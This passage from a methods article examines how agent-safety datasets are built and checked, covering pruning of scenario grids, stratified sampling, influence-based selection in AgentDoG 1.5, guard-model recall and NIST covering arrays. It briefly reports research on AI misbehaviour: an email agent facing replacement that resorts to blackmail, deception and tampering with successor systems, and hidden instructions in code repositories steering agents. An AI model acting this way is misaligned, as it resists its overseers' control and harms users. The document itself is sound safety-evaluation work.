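Gupta and colleagues also have language models review each task description before the generator uses it. To test this review, they planted 105 defects, one at a time, in the description of the drone task and added 15 controls that the models should not flag. They counted a defect as found if either of two models flagged it.

| Defects | Example | Found |
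|---|---|---|
| Easy | a statement that contradicts itself | 83% |
| Medium | an authorization that someone has only requested, where the rules require a granted one | 74% |
| Hard | an incorrect regulatory limit | 60% |

The models raised no false alarms on the controls. For pruning, this is the more important result, because a false alarm would delete a coherent combination. But 15 controls are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound items would still have a 46 percent chance of flagging none of the 15. If it wrongly banned pairs in the five-axis grid at the same rate, it would delete about 40 percent of the coherent cells.

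The experiment also measures deletion errors only indirectly. The models reviewed seven parts of each description, including the decision rules and the possible facts, but the paper's list does not mention the invalid combinations. The models missed 40 percent of the hard defects. A false rule about which patients can walk probably resembles these defects most, because recognizing it takes medical knowledge.

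In PiSAs, the models only advise, and a human author checks their objections against source documents and decides what to change. Authors revised each task roughly four to nine times. Some of their first interpretations were too restrictive, such as marking information off limits that a real decision maker could legitimately need. It is easy to make the same kind of mistake in a pruning rule, which is a reason to have a second reader.

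### Generators that judge drafts or require reasons

Three other generators from 2026 rely less on deletion rules. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write dilemmas for its own safety training. It crosses 12 domains, such as medicine and national security, with three sources of danger: a malicious user, malicious material in the agent's environment and a misaligned model. All 36 combinations are allowed. The model first lists abstract choices between good and bad behavior, then turns each into a scenario of a sentence or two. A separate call to the same model acts as a critic and selects which to keep.

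The critic is instructed to keep doubtful cells because "a usable seed with an imperfect axis is worth more than an empty cell". The only exception is suspected duplicates, which it drops. This is a sensible way to protect unusual combinations, but Zhang and colleagues set no equal quotas, so the number of scenarios per combination could vary widely around the average of 26. They also note that the screening doesn't guarantee that a scenario is correct.

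Some combinations can still be lost before the critic reviews them. The generator assigns each abstract choice to only one of the 12 domains, and the model may skip a choice it can't make work there. If a choice about hiding a measurement error is assigned to creative writing, for example, the model might skip it and never try it in medicine.

Training on the results reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 79.1 to 3.8 percent in a test of whether an email agent facing replacement resorts to acts such as blackmail. An existing training method that used simpler prompts for the same 36 combinations, without the critic, reduced it to 11.6 percent. Most of the improvement evidently didn't depend on the critic, whose contribution is unclear because the two methods differ in several other ways.

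*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) crosses seven categories of risk, such as deception and tampering with successor systems, with six types of scenario, such as games with hidden information and long-term planning. It includes a pairing only if there is a stated reason why that type of scenario could bring out the risk and a description of the behavior that would reveal it. For instance, games with hidden roles suit deception because players can gain by misleading each other. Of the 42 possible pairings, 25 qualify.

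Written reasons make the grid easy to review, and almost every pairing that qualifies should produce usable scenarios. But this rule tends to leave out rare, dangerous combinations. A developer who doesn't immediately see how waste could kill someone would have no reason to write down, so that pair would never enter the grid. An expert using a consistency matrix at least has to consider a pair before ruling it out.

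Within the chosen pairings, Kumarage and colleagues use a language model critic to check whether each draft scenario is realistic and tests the intended risk. If the draft fails, the critic explains what is wrong and another model revises it, up to a set number of times. A difficult scenario can therefore go through several revisions, whereas the filter in *AgentDoG* discards it after one failure.

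*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) avoids most incoherent combinations by specifying suitable tools, environments and pressures for each of 16 subcategories of agent failure, instead of crossing its lists. Human experts write seven examples per subcategory, and a language model expands these into 100 candidates. The paper then uses model scores and fixed rules to select 60, limiting how many share a similar domain, theme or use of tools. With the original examples, this gives 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in total.

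The equal quotas ensure that no subcategory ends up nearly empty, but a rare combination within one can easily be missing. If the experts who specify the tools for a subcategory don't think of emergency calls, the model is unlikely to include them. Human experts also inspected a sample of the scenarios for quality. This can reveal bad scenarios that the selection kept, but not good ones that it rejected, because those aren't in the sample.

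The five approaches differ in who decides and in how much that person or model gets to see.

| Approach | Who or what decides | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ritchey | a group of experts with an outside facilitator | a pair of values |
| Gupta and colleagues | the author of the task | a combination of facts |
| Zhang and colleagues | the same language model that wrote the draft | a draft of one or two sentences |
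| Kumarage and colleagues | the researchers, then a language model | a pairing, then a draft |
| Jia and colleagues | language-model scores and fixed rules | a complete scenario |

A draft scenario is a better basis for judging a cell than the cell's labels. "Waste" and "physical harm" look unrelated until someone describes the blocked emergency phone lines. But a model that reviews its own drafts may miss the same problems it missed when writing them. An outside expert on emergency services would be a better judge, but no developer can hire an expert for every field the grid covers.

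### Catching wrongly deleted cells

Deleting a doubtful pair saves little. For example, banning the pair of wasteful execution and physical harm removes 96 cells, or 0.7 percent of the five-axis grid. At ten trajectories per cell, that saves 960 of 134,400 trajectories. But a wrong ban permanently excludes valid scenarios. Developers should therefore delete pairs that contradict a definition and keep most of the rest.

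Written reasons make the remaining deletions easier to challenge. Ritchey wants experts to record their reasons during the assessment, because they soon forget them, and to have an example ready for any surprising pair they allow. For the ban on pairing waste with physical harm, the reason might be "wasted computing time injures nobody". A reader can see that this covers only one kind of waste, which the label "inconsistent" alone would not show.

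A second person can then review only the most serious deleted cells. Of the 96 cells that the ban deletes, eight combine catastrophic severity with irreversible harm, one for each risk source. Reviewing those eight, which include the emergency-line cell, would take a few minutes.

Before confirming a deletion, developers can ask a language model to write the scenario. A success proves that the cell is coherent, provided that a person agrees the scenario fits the cell's labels. A failure proves much less, because the model may fail even when the cell is coherent. If the model has a 5 percent chance of writing a good scenario for a difficult cell, it needs 59 independent attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The eight most serious cells would need 472 attempts, which is still fewer than the 960 trajectories that the ban was supposed to save.

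For the less serious deletions, checking a random sample is enough to estimate the error rate. If 5 percent of the deleted cells were coherent, a sample of 60 would contain at least one coherent cell about 95 percent of the time. No such check is reported for any of the four generators from 2026, so the share of coherent cells they leave out is unknown.

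## How AgentDoG 1.5 balances its sample and cuts it to a thousand examples

Developers can control how they use their budget without deleting cells. In stratified sampling, they divide the cells into groups called strata, give each stratum a share of the budget, and draw at random within it. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory used a loose version of this for *AgentDoG 1.5*, the guard model it released in May 2026, by thinning out common combinations of risks and keeping rare ones. It then ranked the examples by a score and trained on only the top thousand or so, which may have removed many of the rare combinations it had kept.

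### Three ways to divide a budget

Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 agent tasks and can pay experts to check 300 of them for unsafe behavior. The tasks fall into three strata, each containing many cells. For each stratum, the table shows the true share of unsafe tasks, which the developer doesn't know yet, and the number of checks under three allocations.

| Stratum | Tasks | Unsafe | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
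|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 9,000 | 2% | 270 | 100 | 240 |
| Payments | 900 | 10% | 27 | 100 | 51 |
| Laboratory equipment | 100 | 30% | 3 | 100 | 9 |

If n is the total budget, N the number of tasks, H the number of strata, and N_h and S_h the size and spread of stratum h, the number of checks n_h for that stratum is

proportional: n_h = n × N_h / N

equal: n_h = n / H

Neyman: n_h = n × (N_h × S_h) / (N_1 × S_1 + ... + N_H × S_H)

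Proportional allocation gives each type of task the same share of the checks as its share of all tasks. Laboratory tasks make up 1 percent of the total, so they get 3 of the 300 checks. Although 30 percent of laboratory tasks are unsafe, the experts have a one-in-three chance of finding no unsafe ones among those three.

Equal allocation gives the laboratory stratum 100 checks, enough to cover every task in it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this design to check an AI judge, taking 15 answers from each of nine models so that the check is equally thorough for strong and weak ones. But the raw average no longer reflects ordinary use. The experts would find about 2 unsafe office tasks, 10 unsafe payments and 30 unsafe laboratory tasks. That is 42 in 300, or 14 percent, while the true overall rate is 3 percent.

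Neyman allocation assigns more samples to strata that are large or have varied results. The spread S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. For a yes-or-no result with rate p, it equals √(p × (1 − p)), which is 0.14 for office work, 0.30 for payments and 0.46 for laboratory equipment. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that this allocation minimizes the variance of the estimated overall average for a given budget. In the example, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for proportional allocation and 1.28 for equal allocation.

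But the laboratory stratum still gets only nine checks, because it has little effect on the overall rate. A chemical fire and a misfiled document each count as one unsafe task. A developer could estimate total harm instead of the overall rate. If each laboratory failure did 100 times as much harm as any other, the spread in that stratum would be 100 times as large, and the formula would give it 225 checks. Since it has only 100 tasks, the experts would check them all.

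Developers also have to estimate the spread before using the formula. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, first tests 5 percent of each stratum. In the example, that would be five laboratory tasks, and there is a 16 percent chance that all five would be safe. If they were, the estimated spread would be zero, and a developer who applied the formula literally would check no more laboratory tasks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* reduces this risk by treating each spread as uncertain and continuing to sample strata whose spread is still poorly known.

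### Recovering the overall rate

A developer who samples rare strata heavily can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each result by the inverse of its sampling probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated unsafe tasks = sum of 1 / (probability of drawing the task), over all unsafe tasks in the sample

Under equal allocation, an office task has a 1 in 90 chance of selection, so each unsafe one that the experts find counts as 90. An unsafe payment counts as 9, and an unsafe laboratory task counts as 1. The expected total is 2 × 90 + 10 × 9 + 30 × 1 = 300 unsafe tasks out of 10,000, which matches the true rate of 3 percent.

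The estimate is right on average, but any one sample can miss by a fair amount. If the experts happened to find three unsafe office tasks instead of two, the estimate would rise to 3.9 percent. Weighting also can't account for a cell that had no chance of selection, as would be the case for the laboratory tasks if a developer had pruned them beforehand.

A better allocation often improves the estimate of an average only a little. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that, on a set of general-knowledge questions, equal and proportional allocation had about 91 percent of the mean squared error of uniform sampling, and an approximation of Neyman allocation had about 84 percent.

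The choice matters more when developers are looking for failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested ways of dividing test runs among 70 scenarios, 24 of which never produced a failure. Uniform sampling used 34 percent of its runs on those 24. Two methods that shifted runs toward scenarios with frequent or serious failures used only about 5 percent on the same 24 when given up to 200 runs, but 22 percent when given 700.

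However, a scenario that hasn't failed yet may still be dangerous. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) collected up to 150 responses to each prompt in a safety benchmark. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave no unsafe answer to some prompts in five responses, but later gave one to 16 percent of them. A method that quickly shifts testing away from apparently safe scenarios would miss many of these failures.

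### Why training is different

Developers include extra examples of rare dangers so that a guard model learns to recognize them. Weighting the examples back to their natural frequency would defeat that purpose, and it is unnecessary because training a guard model doesn't involve estimating a true overall rate.

If half of a guard model's training examples are dangerous, it may learn to predict danger too often and raise too many false alarms in ordinary use. Repetition is also a problem, because ten near-copies of one scenario may fill a cell's quota but teach the model little more than a single copy would. A training set therefore needs variety within its strata as well as enough examples in each.

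### A larger grid and soft balancing

*AgentDoG 1.5* adds risks specific to OpenClaw, the agent that works across a user's tools and messages, and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They include contaminated memory, skipped human approval and malicious instructions in a code repository. The 7 new risk sources, 7 new failure modes and 1 new harm bring the grid to 15 × 21 × 11 = 3,465 cells, about three times its original size.

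Of these, 220 combine a risk source written for one of the two agents with a failure mode written for the other. Some of these combinations make sense even though they look incoherent. For example, a hidden instruction in a code repository could lead an agent with access to both the repository and a chat app to send a confidential file to the wrong channel.

As in the original pipeline, the generator draws the three labels independently and checks each finished trajectory. The trajectories that pass include at least one example of each of the 15 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. But some combinations are much more common than others, and the developers were concerned that the common ones would dominate training.

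AgentDoG 1.5 counted examples by single category and by full combination of source, failure and harm. It removed some examples from overrepresented categories and kept rare examples if the trajectory clearly supported the labels. The paper calls this soft balancing because the categories don't have to be the same size.

The result should lie somewhere between proportional and equal allocation. One such compromise, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* also tests, makes each stratum's share proportional to the square root of its size. In the example above, that would give 211 checks to office work, 67 to payments and 22 to laboratory equipment. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives neither a formula nor the frequency above which the developers thinned out a category.

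Soft balancing probably protects many rare dangerous cells, but it can't fill empty ones. The requirement for clear evidence could also exclude difficult cases such as the blocked emergency lines, where the trajectory may not show the deaths.

### How the influence score chooses examples

After balancing the sample, the developers ranked the examples by influence score, which estimates how much training on each example would improve the model's answers to a small set of target prompts. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

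Each target prompt comes with a right answer, which identifies the risk in a trajectory, and a wrong one, which misses or plays it down. For each answer, the developers calculate a gradient, a long list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that answer would change if its internal settings changed slightly. By subtracting the gradient for the wrong answer from the gradient for the right one, they find the direction in which to adjust the model. They then take a weighted average over all target prompts:

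target direction = average of [weight × (gradient for right answer − gradient for wrong answer)]

They also calculate a gradient for each candidate training example and compare it with this direction:

score = candidate's gradient · target direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A high score means training on the example should also push the model toward the right answers to the target prompts. The full method in *PRISM* also corrects for the curvature of the model's error, but the formula in *AgentDoG 1.5* leaves out this correction.

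Each weight is the model's current preference for the right answer over the wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a danger that the model usually misses gets a low weight. Lin and colleagues argue that training can most easily strengthen behavior that the model is already close to. This makes sense for improving average performance with little data, but it can put unfamiliar dangers at a disadvantage.

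Suppose, to simplify, that 19 target prompts concern hidden instructions and one concerns harmful waste, and that the two skills depend on separate parts of the model. With equal weights, an example that teaches the model about hidden instructions would score 19 times as high as an equally strong one about waste. If the model's preference for the right answer were 0.6 for hidden instructions and 0.3 for waste, the ratio would rise to 38.

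In real models, skills overlap, so a trajectory about blocked emergency lines might score well because it teaches the model to trace the consequences of an action, which could help with many other dangers. The trajectory has to teach something that the target prompts test, even if its labels don't match theirs. Lin and colleagues warn that selection may favor only the behavior that the target examples cover, and that poorly chosen targets can exclude useful minority patterns.

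### What a thousand examples can cover

The developers kept about 1,000 of the highest-scoring examples. Even if each came from a different cell, they would fill at most 29 percent of the 3,465 cells. If each example's cell were picked uniformly at random, they would fill about 25 percent on average. If half of the examples show an agent handling the danger safely, the unsafe ones can fill at most 14 percent.

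The actual share could be much lower, because the developers describe no quota for the final ranking. Suppose a rare cell has five examples after balancing and the cut keeps one example in ten. A random cut would have a 41 percent chance of keeping at least one of the five. A ranking might keep all five if they help the model learn what the target prompts test, or it might keep none. *TAKE* (2026), a paper on shrinking text datasets, points out that picking the top-scoring examples independently does not account for how similar they are to each other.

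Experiments on general abilities show that this can be a problem. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the influence method LESS on seven tests of skills such as coding and mathematics in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. Influence scores were much larger for some tests than for others, so LESS chose too many examples for the tests with larger scores. A model trained on the 10 percent of the data that LESS selected averaged 44.4 percent, slightly below the 44.9 percent from random selection.

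Dai and colleagues then put the scores for all target examples on the same scale and repeatedly added the training example that most helped a poorly served target. This raised the average to 46.0 percent. The method can't balance abilities that no target represents, so the targets still have to include the rare danger.

There is also evidence that influence selection can help guard models. Lin and colleagues used it to select from about 2,000 private safety examples and tested the trained model on ATBench. The model did best when trained on 40 percent of the examples, about 800, and every selection rate they tried beat training on the full set. But they measured only how well the model separated safe trajectories from unsafe ones, so the result doesn't show which kinds of danger it learned to recognize.

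*AgentDoG 1.5* doesn't report how many cells still had examples after the cut. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing either the balancing or the influence selection. It does test a different filter, which uses the finished guard model to cut 32,787 trajectories for training agents to 28,705. The project page links to the models and test sets but not to the thousand training examples, so outsiders can't easily count the cells themselves.

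### Better accuracy, but more missed dangers

AgentDoG 1.5, the new guard model, does better than its predecessor on most measures. The table compares versions with about 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For version 1.5, the laboratory trained separate models to give the safety verdict and to name the three categories, and a unified model that does both. Recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the guard catches.

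| Measure | AgentDoG | AgentDoG 1.5 | AgentDoG 1.5, unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge accuracy | 91.8% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| R-Judge recall | 98.5% | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| ATBench accuracy | 64.0% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| ATBench recall | 88.9% | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| Correct risk source | 46.8% | 75.2% | 24.1% |
| Correct failure mode | 16.5% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Correct harm | 40.6% | 62.9% | 28.4% |

Accuracy in naming categories improves greatly. If errors on the three axes are independent, the share of unsafe ATBench trajectories with all three labels right rises from about 3 to 13 percent. Even if the errors aren't independent, the share can't exceed 27.5 percent, which is the model's accuracy on failure mode.

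The higher accuracy on ATBench comes entirely from fewer false alarms, which fall from about 305 to 178 among the 503 safe trajectories. Over the same 1,000 trajectories, the guard misses more unsafe ones, about 98 instead of 55. The unified model is the most accurate of the three but misses about 121. Fewer false alarms make a guard more practical, but these figures don't show whether the additional misses are minor errors or rare catastrophes.

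Average accuracy can also hide a complete failure in a small cell. A cell with one trajectory in ATBench accounts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If version 1.5 had newly failed on ten such cells, it would have lost one point, and gains on common dangers could easily offset that. Most cells have no trajectory in ATBench. The laboratory also tests the model on separate benchmarks for OpenClaw and Codex, where it reaches 84.0 and 80.0 percent accuracy. But the three benchmarks together contain only 1,043 unsafe trajectories, so they can cover at most 30 percent of the cells in the larger grid.

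An average can hide failures on individual prompts. When *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 150, the overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

The results also don't show whether balancing or selection caused the improvement. Version 1.5 starts from a newer base model and learns from explanations written by GPT-5.4, and the model that names categories is also trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct labels. To separate these effects, researchers could train the same base model on four sets of 1,000 examples from one pool: one random, one balanced, one chosen by influence score, and one made up of the highest-scoring examples within each stratum. They would then need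 to compare the models on rare dangerous cells, with enough test trajectories in each to measure recall.

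## NIST's studies of software failures and the covering arrays built on them

The soft balancing in *AgentDoG 1.5* can keep a rare combination of risks only if the random draws produced it. Software testers can guarantee that smaller combinations appear by using a covering array, which contains every pair of values, or every triple or quadruple, however rarely they would occur by chance. They usually don't try to cover every full combination, because studies have found that most software failures require only one or two conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose researchers began studying the question in the late 1990s.

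### Counting the conditions behind a failure

NIST researchers read reports of software failures and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to cause each failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. That failure has two conditions, so any test set that includes every pair of settings will trigger it.

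The medical reports came from 15 years of recalls collected by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers took the browser and server reports from the public bug databases for early versions of Mozilla and Apache. They also analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and processing scientific data. Later work added network security software and a module of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Researchers had deliberately planted the errors in the TCAS module.

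Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) compile the six sets of results in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide. The percentages are cumulative, so the column for two conditions includes the failures that needed only one.

| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
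| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| TCAS | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. But the share that testing every pair of conditions would catch ranges from 97 percent for medical devices to 62 percent for network security and 53 percent for the planted errors. Fewer conditions were needed in a narrower set of 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker make a service unavailable. One condition was enough for 93 percent of them, and none needed more than three.

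One possible explanation is that programmers seldom write complicated conditions. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74 percent depended on a single variable and under 1 percent on more than four. However, most of the failures in the table needed more conditions than that. The guide suggests that testing and use remove the simple failures first and leave the harder ones. The network security products, which were already in use, fit this explanation, since only 17 percent of their failures involved a single condition. But the medical devices were also in use, and two thirds of their failures involved just one.

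### What failure reports leave out

A report exists only if the failure happened and somebody noticed it. A fault that needs seven unusual conditions to cause a failure could be present in all six systems without ever having caused one. Many reports also lack detail. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, only 109 gave enough information to count the conditions. In some browser and server reports, the researchers couldn't tell whether a condition was necessary or merely present. They counted the doubtful conditions, so some of the higher counts may be too high.

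For rare dangerous cells, it matters more that the percentages count every failure equally, regardless of harm. Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* covers only failures that caused no death or injury, so the 97 percent figure for medical devices isn't direct evidence about failures that kill people.

Well-known disasters also give mixed evidence. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number. The only condition needed for that failure was a higher horizontal velocity than the previous model had reached. A zero in one database field crashed the network of the warship USS Yorktown. But the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft failed after a complex series of events that left critical processes waiting for one another. Kuhn and colleagues discuss all three cases in the 2004 paper.

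Covering arrays rely on the fact that if no failure in a program needs more than t conditions, testing every combination of t values is as good as testing everything. Nobody can know t in advance for a new program, so testers estimate it from similar ones. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* now calls the pattern the interaction rule and describes tests of all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

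### Building a small array

Testers write a covering array as a table with one row per cell and one column per axis. The number t is the array's strength, which is 2 if the array covers all pairs and 3 if it covers all triples. Dataset B in the earlier toy table of risk sources, harms and reversibility has strength 2 because its four rows cover all twelve pairs.

Suppose a developer adds a fourth axis for the agent's failure, with the values "waste" and "wrong parameter". This creates twelve more pairs, because each new value can meet six old ones. IPOG, the algorithm behind NIST's free tool ACTS, extends an array in this way, one axis at a time:

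1. It lists every combination of the first t axes. For pairs, these are the four combinations of risk source and harm.
2. It adds the next axis as a column. Going down the rows, it picks the value that completes the most pairs not yet covered. Adding reversibility in this way produces dataset B.
3. If some pairs are still missing, it adds rows for them and leaves the other positions in those rows free.
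4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each further axis.

For the new failure axis, the result looks like this:

| Row | Risk source | Harm | Reversibility | Failure | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | financial | reversible | waste | 3 |
| 2 | user | physical | irreversible | wrong parameter | 3 |
| 3 | tool | financial | irreversible | waste | 2 |
| 4 | tool | physical | reversible | wrong parameter | 2 |
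| 5 | free | physical | free | waste | 1 |
| 6 | free | financial | free | wrong parameter | 1 |

The four existing rows cover ten of the new pairs and leave two uncovered. One of these, waste with physical harm, gets its own row. The developer can choose what goes in that row's free positions, for example by making the harm irreversible.

IPOG is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead, and here it uses one row more than necessary. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues) shows a five-row array for four two-valued axes. Testers accept a few extra rows because greedy methods are fast. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008), a magazine article that preceded the guide of the same name, reports a case in which IPOG took 4.2 seconds and an older tool took 5,400 seconds to produce a worse result. AETG,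 another greedy method, builds one complete row at a time and chooses each row for the number of new pairs it covers.

### How many rows the five-axis grid needs

A row contains only one combination of values from any given t axes. An array therefore needs at least as many rows as the t longest axes have combinations:

minimum rows ≥ product of the lengths of the t longest axes

In the five-axis grid, the longest axes are failure mode (14 values), harm (10), risk source (8) and severity (4).

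| Strength | Minimum rows | Share of the 13,440 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (pairs) | 14 × 10 = 140 | 1.0% |
| 3 (triples) | 14 × 10 × 8 = 1,120 | 8.3% |
| 4 (quadruples) | 14 × 10 × 8 × 4 = 4,480 | 33.3% |

For pairs, 140 rows are also enough if no combination is banned. Each pair of failure mode and harm gets one row. For eight failure modes and eight harms, the other three axes can be filled in with a known pattern (three mutually orthogonal Latin squares) that produces every remaining pair of values within 64 rows. The other 76 rows can repeat the pattern. For triples and quadruples, the true minimum may be higher than the bound.

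The reduction for the five-axis grid is small by the standards of software testing. In *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012) describe a system with nine axes of three to five values each, which give 172,800 combinations. Just 29 tests cover every pair of values, about one test for every 6,000 combinations. The five-axis grid needs one row for every 96 cells because it has fewer axes and some of them are long.

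For n axes with v values each, the number of rows in a covering array of strength t grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n. Lengthening the axes or raising the strength therefore adds many more rows than adding axes does. For 20 axes of five values, IPOG needs 444 rows to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all quadruples. With 30 axes, it needs only 3,749 rows for quadruples. A developer could therefore add several short axes to an agent safety grid, such as the user's urgency or the number of people affected, without adding many rows.

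Random draws can reach the same coverage, but they take more tests because they repeat combinations already covered. For ten axes with four values each, an array covers every triple in 151 rows, while random testing takes about 914. In the five-axis grid, uniform draws would take about 770 rows on average just to cover the 140 pairs of failure mode and harm.

An array of 140 rows contains all 568 pairs in the grid, but only about 1 percent of the cells. It can include at most 140 of the 1,120 triples from the three longest axes (12.5 percent) and about 35 percent of all 3,828 triples in the grid.

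The array can miss a rare danger, such as the cell in which repeated fire reports block emergency lines. Only one of the 140 rows combines wasteful execution with physical harm. The other three axes can complete that row in 96 ways, so if the array is otherwise arbitrary, the chance that it contains this cell is about 1 percent. The row still has some value because a developer must work out how waste could injure someone. But if the row also specifies minor harm that is reversible at once, a scenario in which someone is bruised would satisfy it.

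Developers can improve the odds by covering some axes at a higher strength than others, which ACTS supports. To include every combination of failure mode, harm, severity and reversibility, they need at least 14 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 1,680 rows, far fewer than the 4,480 for all quadruples. One of these rows would describe waste that causes catastrophic, irreversible physical harm, though its risk source could be any of those listed.

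Putting known dangers into the array by hand takes even fewer rows. In this process, called seeding, testers fix certain rows first and have the tool build the rest around them. One seeded cell need not lengthen the 140-row array, since a developer can swap the names of values within each column until one row matches the cell. Seeding all eight combinations of waste with catastrophic, irreversible physical harm, one for each risk source, brings the array to 147 rows. Seeding works only for dangers that someone has already thought of, but the other rows can include pairs that nobody has considered.

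### Banned combinations

Some rows of an array may be incoherent, and deleting them breaks the coverage guarantee. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives a nine-row array for a word processor's font settings, which have 72 combinations. The settings are style, underlining, underline color, superscript and subscript. No character can be both superscript and subscript, but three of the nine rows turn both on. Deleting those rows to satisfy this one constraint also removes 13 of the 56 valid pairs (23 percent), such as bold with underlining, because they appear in no other row.

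The shortest possible array for the five-axis grid is just as fragile. If a catastrophe by definition can't be reversed at once, and the values are spread evenly, about 12 of the 140 rows combine a catastrophe with immediate reversal. Each of those rows also has the only instance of some pair of failure mode and harm, so deleting the row loses that pair. There is a one-in-twelve chance that waste with physical harm is among the lost pairs.

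Testers who already have a finished array can reduce the number of invalid rows they must delete by changing which axis is assigned to which column. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2019) search for such an assignment in *Using Parameter Mapping to Avoid Forbidden Tuples in a Covering Array*. It is usually better to account for constraints while building the array, so that every valid pair appears in a valid row. But Wu and colleagues found that only 32 percent of studies on generating such test sets took constraints into account.

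*Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation Using Forbidden Tuples* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) distinguishes two ways to exclude impossible combinations. A tool can keep a list of forbidden tuples, combinations of values that must not appear together, and check each row against the list while filling in the row. Or it can pass the rules to a constraint solver, a general program that determines whether any set of values satisfies them all. On 35 systems, ACTS with forbidden tuples was faster than PICT, a tool that uses constraint solving, and up to 100 times faster for some large systems.

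Speed matters because bans make the smallest pairwise array much harder to find. When every axis has two values, a simple formula gives that array. Serra and colleagues explain that the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This matters less to developers with 13,440 cells, because an ordinary program can list all the valid ones, though it would struggle if they added twenty more axes.

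Bans can also combine to exclude pairs that nobody banned. Suppose a developer believes that waste can always be undone at once, and therefore bans wasteful execution with the reversibility values "at a cost" and "never". Every remaining cell with waste then has the value "at once". Since no catastrophe can have that value, the developer has also ruled out every catastrophe caused by waste, although their belief was only about reversibility.

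A tool has to work out such implied bans while it builds the array. Otherwise, it may put waste and catastrophe in the same row, a pair the developer didn't explicitly ban, and then have no allowed value for reversibility. Showing the implied bans to the developer can also reveal mistakes. Someone who accepted "waste is always reversible" may reconsider after seeing the implied ban, "waste is never catastrophic".

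Wu and colleagues also distinguish hard constraints, which describe tests that cannot run, from soft ones, which describe tests that someone considers unnecessary. A contradiction in the definitions is a hard constraint, while a belief that waste injures nobody is at most a soft one. Dropping tests because of that belief would be pruning by judgement, with all the risks described for morphological analysis.

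### Covered on paper but never tested

Even a valid row may fail to test the combinations it contains. Yilmaz calls this a masking effect in *Test Case-Aware Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. For example, if a program crashes early in a test, the later steps go untested, but the tester may still count every pair in that row as covered.

Yilmaz looked at tests that are skipped under certain settings, including 378 of 3,789 tests for the Apache server and 337 of 738 for the MySQL database. In an invented example with four settings and three tests, skipped runs left 8 of 72 required combinations (11 percent) untested. Yilmaz proposes planning for each test separately. This raises the number of configurations in the example from 8 to 16, but the number of test runs stays at 24 because each test runs only where it can.

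Masking can easily occur with agents. Suppose the only row that pairs waste with physical harm also has direct prompt injection as its risk source. A guard model might flag the trajectory because of the malicious instruction, without detecting that the repeated calls are blocking emergency lines. The verdict would be correct, so the developer would record the pair as tested. The developer would be less likely to make this mistake if the guard also had to name the failure mode and the harm.

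Rejected drafts have a similar effect when language models write the trajectories. At the 52 percent pass rate reported in *AgentDoG*, one attempt at each of 140 rows would leave about 73 trajectories, so about 67 pairs of failure mode and harm would be missing. Developers would therefore have to retry each row until a draft passed, which would take about 269 attempts if all rows were equally difficult. If a row keeps failing, they can move its pairs to other rows. Yilmaz describes an earlier method for software that does this by finding the combinations that a failure masked and scheduling them again.

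### Measuring a dataset that already exists

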